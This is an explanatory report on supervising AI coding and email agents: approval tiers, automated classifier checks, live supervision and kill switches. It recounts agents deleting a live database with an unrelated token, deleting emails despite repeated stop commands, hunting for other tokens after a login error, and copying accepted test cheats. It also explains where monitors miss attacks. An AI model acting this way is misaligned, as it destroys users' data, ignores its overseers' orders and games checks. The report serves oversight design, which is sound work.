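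Cloudflare also shows developers how to require several approvers. The sample code counts approvals and rejects a second one from the same person, which makes it a simple go/no-go poll. Unlike a launch team's poll, however, it doesn't require approval from specific positions. Two database administrators could release the emails without approval from customer service, the team that will have to answer the replies.

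### Which actions need approval

Most systems sort actions into tiers. For the customer database, they might look like this:

| Tier | What the harness does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Executes the action | Searching for duplicates |
| Notify | Executes the action and tells a person | Making a new backup |
| Block until approved | Waits for a decision | Emailing customers |
| Deny | Refuses without asking anyone | Deleting the only backup |

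The notify tier suits actions that someone can still reverse after reading the message. According to Wang and colleagues, Cursor gives company administrators a similar scale, from "allow" and "warn" through a stricter form of approval to "deny".

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how a harness can apply such rules in order, checking the deny rules first, then the allow rules, and sending whatever remains to a person. Like Dayos's scoring, the sorting depends on both reversibility and possible damage, since one often doesn't predict the other. Nobody can recall an email to a colleague, but a mistake in it rarely matters. A wrong price list is easy to correct, yet it could cost the company a lot if customers order from it before the correction.

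Several people may set the tiers. Zhou and colleagues describe settings at the level of the user, the project and the organisation, where projects cannot override the organisation's rules. The sales manager could then ask for extra prompts but couldn't switch off a company rule on mass emails. A developer working alone with a coding agent has no organisation's rules to follow, and both writes the rules and answers the prompts, so has a reason to loosen the rules when the prompts become annoying.

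### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its live database in a post on X on 25 April 2026, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion happened the day before, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

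PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know the token could be used for anything else. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Crane was monitoring the agent at the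 time and could do nothing about it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but this one fits what happened.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday he reported that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirming that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

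Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules, but he was harsher on Railway, whose API had deleted live data without asking for confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that the API had worked as it always had. It runs any request sent with a valid token, and automated deployment scripts rely on this.

However, Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but its programming interface had no such delay. Another customer had lost a volume through the interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee said in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours covered only deletions made on the website. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X considered user error by PocketOS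 an equally plausible cause.

### What each remedy would have done

A prompt in Cursor could have stopped the deletion. According to Wang and colleagues, Cursor asks before running shell commands by default, but users can switch to an Auto-Run mode that skips the prompts. Crane does not say in his post which setting he was using. With a prompt, he would probably have seen a line of code containing "volumeDelete" and an identification number. The word is a clear warning, but he couldn't have told from the number whether the volume was live. Someone who believed the agent was working in staging might have approved the command.

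A confirmation step at Railway would have covered every tool that used the token, whatever the tool's settings. Railway also knew which service was using the volume and could have named it in the request. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name is the weakest of these, since an agent that can send a deletion request can usually send a name as well. A text message works if the agent can't read the phone. A script that deletes old test volumes every night would have to wait for a person to confirm, unless the rule applied only to live data.

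Railway (2026) chose a delay instead, announcing on 1 May that deletions through its API now also wait 48 hours. By August it was emailing customers a link to restore the deleted volume. In effect, Railway moved deletion from the allow tier to the notify tier. With these changes, PocketOS might still have gone offline, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon. The delay can also confuse customers. One, posting as meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw that a volume was still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it.

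**Narrower credentials** would not have depended on anyone's judgement in the moment. Abdelwahab notes that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious. A token for staging alone could not have touched the live database. But Crane needed to manage web addresses, and if those belonged to the live service, a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete its storage. He needed a limit on the type of operation. With a token that could only change web addresses, the deletion request would have failed. *genai_genie:delete*, a documentation page from the cloud provider DigitalOcean, shows such a limit for one product, where deleting requires a separate permission from viewing.

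**Separate backups** would have shortened the recovery but not prevented the deletion. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also had off-site copies for disasters, and that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. But for most of the weekend, Crane could neither see nor restore those copies. A company needs at least one backup that it can restore without the provider's help, stored in an account whose credentials the agent cannot reach.

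### Why the agent cannot be the one to decide

By Crane's account, the agent deleted PocketOS's volume even though Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own written safety rules were both in place. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive "git commands", which are commands to a tool for tracking code, so it arguably didn't cover a request to a storage provider.

Explicit instructions to wait for approval can fail. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of rules that users write for an agent in plain language, because the model that might misbehave also interprets them.

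An agent that asks only when it is unsure also won't ask when it is confident and wrong, which may be when it makes its most dangerous mistakes. For example, it might firmly believe that a live volume belongs to staging. Microsoft's Agent Framework, which Wang and colleagues surveyed, can pass a decision to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. That would have helped PocketOS only if the agent had doubted its guess.

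*SemaClaw* separates the agent's own questions from requests for permission. The agent may ask the user a question whenever it chooses, such as which of two addresses is current. The software around the agent handles permission, pausing to ask the user whenever the agent tries to use a tool that requires consent. The pause has to come before the action because agents work so fast. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

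### What the prompt shows and how much it covers

Wang and colleagues found large differences in what products show the approver. The default prompt in Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks for permission with almost no context. Claude Code shows the raw command, which non-programmers usually can't read. For file edits, it marks the lines that would change. Displays are most informative for plans and file edits, but the most common prompts are for single commands and tend to show one line of code.

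Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what an action will do, including all its arguments. For a mass email to 1,200 customers, a full list of addresses would follow that advice but wouldn't help the approver decide. A one-line summary would be more useful, such as "Send 1,200 customers a new account number; you cannot recall these emails".

Developers also have to decide how many actions each approval covers. A single prompt can cover the whole batch of emails, instead of 1,200 separate prompts. This works well because the emails are nearly identical, so the approver can judge the rest from a sample. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. A plan is easier to read than a series of commands, but it can hide a consequential action. At PocketOS, for example, "Fix the credential problem in staging" would have looked like a reasonable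 plan.

The broadest answer is "always allow", which covers every future action of the same type. Wang and colleagues found that this is the most common way of reducing prompts and the worst for long-term security, because each click gives the agent more permissions, which users rarely revoke. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume used curl, a standard command for contacting web services, so a developer who had once clicked "always allow" for curl would have seen no prompt.

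### Too many prompts

The main objection to requiring approval for each action is that reviewers get fatigued. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to reorganise the login code in Claude Code can produce dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's work. After enough harmless prompts, people start to click "allow" without reading. The company then has a record of human approval for actions that nobody considered, which may be worse than no record because people assume that someone checked.

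Wang and colleagues accept most of this and call such users "OK-button machines". They propose asking for approval less often and with better prompts. They compare approval prompts to the warnings that browsers show before opening an insecure website. Most people ignored the early versions, and some argued for dropping them. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer of them and made the safe choice automatic. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a browser warning concerns one familiar kind of danger, while an agent's next command could be almost anything.

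One way to ask for approval less often is to put the agent in a sandbox, where its actions can't affect anything outside, and ask only when it tries to leave. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It works only if the boundary is in the right place. At PocketOS, a sandbox would have had to treat a request to Railway as leaving, even though developers who use Railway may want their agents to contact it all the time.

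Settling unclear points before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, also reduces the number of approval prompts. The sales manager could decide in advance what to do about a father and son with the same name, which would avoid a prompt for each pair.

Software can also estimate how risky each action is and show a prompt only above some threshold. Wang and colleagues consider this the most promising approach. In controlled experiments, a research system called RTBAS stopped every targeted attack with a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. The approver sees only the actions that the software flags, so a dangerous action rated as safe goes ahead without review.

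## Automated checks, with people called in by exception

Supporters of automated checks accept that software will sometimes rate a dangerous action as safe. They would still let it decide, because many users have already stopped deciding for themselves. Without an automated check, those users would have no check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started with the prompts switched off. In June 2026, nearly half of its active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to cover almost any command. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff let their agent run any command beginning with "python", even though Python code can do nearly anything on a computer (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent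 actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

Software can also keep up with an agent. The deletion at PocketOS happened too fast for a person to stop, but an automated check evaluates each action before it runs. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. In Anthropic's own experiment, it also stopped many more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

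Automated checks let an agent keep working overnight, when no one is awake to approve its actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. With approval prompts, it might have stopped at 10:05 and waited for him to wake up.

When people don't have to check routine actions, they can give more attention to the few that need it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reversed changes. This target is useful because the team can tell from a rise in either number that it has cut review too far.

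### Software in the last seconds of a countdown

Launch teams also hand control to software when people would be too slow. In roughly the last half minute, a launch sequencer runs the countdown and stops it if a reading goes out of range.

But the launch team has already polled "go" by then, so the sequencer guards a decision people have made. It also compares readings with limits that engineers wrote down and justified beforehand, while a check on an agent often has to interpret a sentence, for example to decide whether "clean up the old branches" covers copies of the code on a shared server. And the sequencer has control for seconds, while an agent may work under its check all night. The closest match to a countdown would be a workflow in which a person approves the plan and its limits, and software stops the agent if it goes outside them.

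### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code in which a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, rules on actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of decisions:

1. The user's and the company's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it through and an ask rule brings up a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would cover almost any command.
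2. Claude may read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, apart from some protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier refuses, Claude receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, except simple lookups. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company withholds Claude's explanations from the classifier because an agent can produce persuasive arguments for a bad action, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also withholds the results of tool calls because they may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page to give the agent new instructions. A separate program scans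 these results for such text and adds a warning before Claude reads them.

If Claude looks up a job number and then cancels that job, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from the lookup or Claude made it up, because it doesn't see the lookup's result. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

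The classifier checks each action in up to two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to err towards blocking, which clears most actions. In the second, the classifier reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

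### What it blocks

When auto mode launched, its classifier had more than twenty blocking rules, and Anthropic has added many since. The rules cover destroying data, weakening security, using credentials or code that the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. Some closely match what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens, which the classifier would now block. A later rule blocks Claude from deleting a resource that holds data unless Claude created it in that session or the user named it.

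A user can override most of these rules by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The built-in exception is data exfiltration, which means sending code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve it, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add other exceptions.

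The rules mostly test whether the user wanted an action, not whether the work is correct. In the customer database example, the sales manager asked for the merge and the emails, so the classifier could allow both even if the merge had combined the wrong customers. It would be more likely to stop the backup's deletion, which nobody requested. A fixed hold before the emails were sent would give someone a chance to find the incorrect merges.

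### When a person comes back in

If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. In unattended runs, where there may be nobody to ask, Anthropic's original design ended the run at the limit, but according to the later documentation, the refused action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

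According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Anthropic's servers now do some of the checking for Claude Code, which denies an action if a server reviewing the session returns no verdict on it. The inspection rule for nuclear plants treats a missing answer the same way.

Auto mode returns to manual approval in response to refusals, so no person is called in when the classifier wrongly allows an action. A company that already knows which steps are critical can create a fixed hold inside auto mode by writing an ask rule for them, which always brings up a prompt that the classifier cannot answer. Telling Claude "don't push until I review" also works for a while, but the classifier can lose the instruction when the software shortens a long conversation.

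### From preview to default in five months

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the research preview of auto mode to 24 March 2026. In its announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic offered the preview to Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week, and that administrators at larger companies would get an email before any change. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, where sessions still start with manual approval.

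The test results Anthropic published with the August announcement apply only to Claude Code. A coding agent mostly works on files with a recorded history, so its mistakes are often reversible. An agent that handles someone's email has no such history, and the published tests don't measure how well the check works for that kind of agent.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox and has to ask before doing anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the same requests need approval as before, but a second agent now decides whether to approve them.

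| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the check | Actions that the user's rules don't settle, apart from reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use tools that need approval |
| What the check receives | The user's messages, standing instructions and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
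| Model behind the check | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of April 2026 |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in total | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code prompts the user | Codex stops its current turn |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox, and the other 720 would previously have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

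Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what information a check should receive. Anthropic found that its classifier caught fewer dangerous actions when it also received Claude's messages and the results of tool calls. OpenAI's reviewer receives both and can look up more information. Looking things up might help in a case like PocketOS, where the reviewer would need to find out whether a volume was live. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

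In tests on invented cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of prompt injections of several common kinds. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

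### How much the checks miss

Anthropic tested its original classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In some, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

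Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the classifier, a practice known as red-teaming. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It passed the successful ones to Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, where attacks this malicious are rare.

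Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% with no check at all, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. It is more informative about Auto-review, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which may do better.

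All these figures come from the companies that sell the products or from testers they worked with. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. Some of the most enthusiastic users already do. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll company, told Vorwerck that he checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

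### A supervisor that can change the action

Auto mode and Auto-review can refuse an action but leave the agent to find a better one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors that could replace the agent's action with their own. Such a supervisor can rescue a failing run, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded.

The test simulated the back office of an online shop, with traps such as outdated policies and customers who share a name. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the run so far and the proposed action. It could let the action go ahead or, only once per run, replace it. It didn't know how the run would end.

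To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action. They let the same agent finish five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own, then compared the success rates. This avoids crediting the supervisor when the agent would have recovered by itself.

| Supervisor | Change in success rate on 62 failing runs | Interventions on 25 runs heading for success | Change in success rate on those 25 |
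|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 2 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 points | 3 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 points | 1 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 points | 8 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 points | 3 | 0.0 points |

The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs, so their scores depended mostly on when they stepped in and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair rate on the same runs was 45.2 points higher when it could study the whole record afterwards and knew that the run had failed. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, which left the later decision to the agent that was making the mistakes. A company could therefore pick a poor supervisor if it judges candidates by how well they explain past failures.

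Needless interventions did almost no harm here. Most replaced one refund or email with another, and the agent still finished the task. In one of the after-the-fact repairs, however, the agent succeeded in three of five replays with its own action and in none after Gemini 3.8 Flash substituted a different refund.

False alarms would matter more if a person had to respond to each one. Most runs in the test were heading for failure, which wouldn't be true of an agent a company had chosen to deploy. If an agent fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's false alarm rate would interrupt about 300 of the 950 good ones. At Claude Haiku 5.5's rate, it would interrupt 38. These rates are rough because they come from 25 runs in a single simulation.

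### When agents learn from what a check accepts

An automated check can also influence how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Software usually labelled these submissions "accepted" if they passed the tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

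When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. These agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also copied cheats, some less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

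Vaid then had a fellow agent, running on the same model as the workers, review the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat too. If many agents share a log, each refused action could lead others to try it, and the check would then have to catch every attempt. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

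The study measured how accepted cheats affect workers, but not whether they also make reviewers more lenient. They might, given that Anthropic's classifier sometimes took one earlier approval as permission for the next action. A company whose agents check one another could limit this risk by giving the reviewer the written criteria and the proposed action, without a list of what other reviewers have allowed.

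### Checkers built like the agents they check

A Claude model checks Claude in auto mode, and a GPT model checks a GPT model in Auto-review. Critics can argue that two models with similar training will misread the same instruction in the same way, so the checker adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a month and its checker catches 90% of dangerous actions in general. About one action a month gets through if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but several might if the checker tends to misjudge the same situations as the agent.

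The evidence is indirect and mixed. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of Claude's real excesses but only 5.7% of invented attempts to leak data. Shared blind spots would produce this gap, but the real cases also depended on what the user had agreed to, which may be harder to judge. By contrast, Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat by agents running on its own model. In Canale and Soulis's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two best supervisors, even though agents running on the same model had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs.

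Trębacz and colleagues suggest why a model might catch the kind of mistake it makes itself. The working agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. This helps when the agent has overlooked something the reviewer can notice, but not when both lack the same fact. At PocketOS, a reviewer that received only the deletion request would have had no more information than the agent about whether the volume was live. It might still have refused because nobody had asked for the deletion.

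A checker from another company might reduce the overlap, but models trained on much of the same text may still share some errors. Checks that don't use a language model, such as the order count at hold A, avoid the problem where they are available.

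## Watching a running agent and interrupting it

Approval prompts and automated checks mostly cover one action at a time. Supporters of live supervision think people judge an agent better by watching where its work is heading. They would put gates before the few irreversible steps, let the agent run freely otherwise, and give the person watching a reliable way to interrupt it.

### The case for few gates and a strong brake

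An agent's run can go wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable after the one before, so a person who sees only one step has little reason to refuse it. An approver can learn almost nothing from a single command to merge customer records 20,418 and 20,977. Someone following the whole run might see that the agent has merged 900 records where last month's run merged 200, or that it has met the same error four times and tried something more drastic each time.

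Approving every tool call is also impractical for long tasks. If an agent makes 400 tool calls and each approval takes 30 seconds, the agent spends more than three hours waiting, and someone has to stay at the screen throughout.

Few steps may need a gate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the run. Even if the true share were three times as high, an agent that stopped only for those calls would work uninterrupted most of the time. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action.

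### What experienced users do

The same study found that experienced Claude Code users more often let Claude run without any manual approval, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

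Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption. The study didn't measure how many of those turns someone should have stopped. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident programmers from the start.

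In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Preventing damage isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how often people steer the agent, and it's weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous action in time.

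The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most are short enough to watch from start to finish. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. People seem to supervise less as the work gets harder. Among Anthropic's other customers, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

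Independent data suggest that users often wait for the result before they object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected afterwards in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that its code had failed. Objecting afterwards is fine for code, which a developer can decline to use, but it is too late for a mass email that the agent has already sent.

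Agents can also pause to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude did this more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In data covering eight coding agents, Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask. These findings can both be true, since users rarely interrupt either, but a supervisor can't count on an agent to ask before it makes a mistake.

### Summer Yue's inbox

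Live supervision depends on the agent stopping when someone tells it to. In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent did not stop when she told it to. Yue, whose job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs was to get AI models to do what people intend, had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and instructing it from her phone.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained Yue's trust on small tasks. She then pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

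The real inbox was far larger than the test one. When a conversation outgrows the text a model can take in at once, many harnesses condense the earlier part into a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction but kept its access to her mail and a general idea of the task. Willison (2026) reproduced her explanation and a screenshot of the chat on his blog.

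The agent began deleting messages. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. One contained a note about a "nuclear option", which would put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. There was also a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini.

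Gizmodo reported that the agent later said it remembered Yue's rule and had violated it. That seems to contradict her explanation, but such confessions are unreliable, and the agent might have found the rule again in its records. Compaction is still the more likely cause, though not a certain one.

Yue did what supporters of live supervision ask of a supervisor. She noticed the problem as it happened, recognized that the agent was doing something she had forbidden, and told it to stop at least three times. She couldn't have foreseen the problem from her careful trial, because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. The agent's weeks of good suggestions also gave her no evidence about whether she could halt it from her phone.

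### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

A message such as "STOP OPENCLAW" is a request. For it to work, the harness has to pass it to the model promptly, but some harnesses hold new messages until the current series of actions ends. The model then has to prioritize the message over its current task, stop, and cancel whatever it has already started. Any of these steps could have failed in Yue's case.

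A stop enforced outside the agent skips all of them. If Yue ends the program on the Mac mini, nothing is left to execute what the model would have written next. Hemingway (2026) makes this a design principle in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, advising companies to keep such controls outside the agent's reasoning. The Shuttle's hold switches similarly acted on the computer that ran the count.

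Asking an agent to finish its current batch and report can leave less to clean up than stopping it immediately, because an agent halfway through a merge may be able to identify which records it has changed. A supervisor can reasonably ask first when a few more actions would do little harm. An enforced stop is still necessary in case the agent doesn't comply, and for situations where waiting to see whether it complies is too risky.

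### What a working abort needs

Many products already give users some way to stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of the features of deployed agents, records that a user of Claude Code can pause or stop it at any time. This is enough for a programmer watching one session, but not for a company that runs the customer database merge overnight with several agents and a mail service.

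A stop command needs a channel that doesn't pass through the model. The harness could check a shared "stop" setting before each tool call, and the sales manager could change that setting from a phone. The harness should also stop if it can't read the setting, which engineers call failing closed. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) built and tried four such controls: an external stop combined with a cap on the agent's work cycles, a spending limit, a pause until a person approved, and a breaker for persistent loops. A loop breaker or a cap might have helped Yue even while her phone was useless. These are one practitioner's demonstrations, so they are better evidence that such controls are easy to build than that they work reliably in a large company.

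An operator can also interrupt an agent by cutting off its access to the model. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced what it calls an AI Kill Switch, which controls access to AI models. An agent can't choose another action without its model. But a script the agent has already started, such as one that deletes files, doesn't need the model and will keep running until it finishes or something else stops it.

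For that reason, the company must also be able to revoke the agent's credentials. The agent in the customer database example might hold a database password, a key to the mail service and a token for the backup storage. Dodds (2026), in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place*, asks how many places someone would have to visit to cut off a misbehaving agent. If the answer is three websites with separate logins, the agent can keep working for several more minutes. Dodds was writing for Kody, which sells a service that lets agents use credentials without seeing them, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The commit adapter in *Guarded Commits* would also give the company a single thing to switch off.

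The halt also has to stop work that the agent has handed off. Baumann and colleagues found that in 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent, a second agent it starts to do part of the work. A subagent may keep running after its parent stops, depending on the harness, and queued jobs may too. If the agent has already passed 1,180 emails to the mail service, stopping the agent won't keep them from going out to customers, so someone has to pause the mail queue. Hemingway recommends a switch that stops all of a company's agents, so that nobody has to work out in an emergency which ones are involved.

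The company also has to consider what state a stop leaves its systems in. For the merge, a safe state might mean that the current batch of 100 is complete, the orders table is unlocked, the mail queue is paused and the backup still exists. Reaching that state takes a little time, so the company needs two settings, one that lets the batch finish and one that stops the agent immediately. The immediate stop is right when the agent has started deleting backups, even if it leaves some records half merged. The company must then decide who repairs those records and how. Hemingway's recommendations include quarantine and rollback, meaning the company isolates the agent and reverses its changes.

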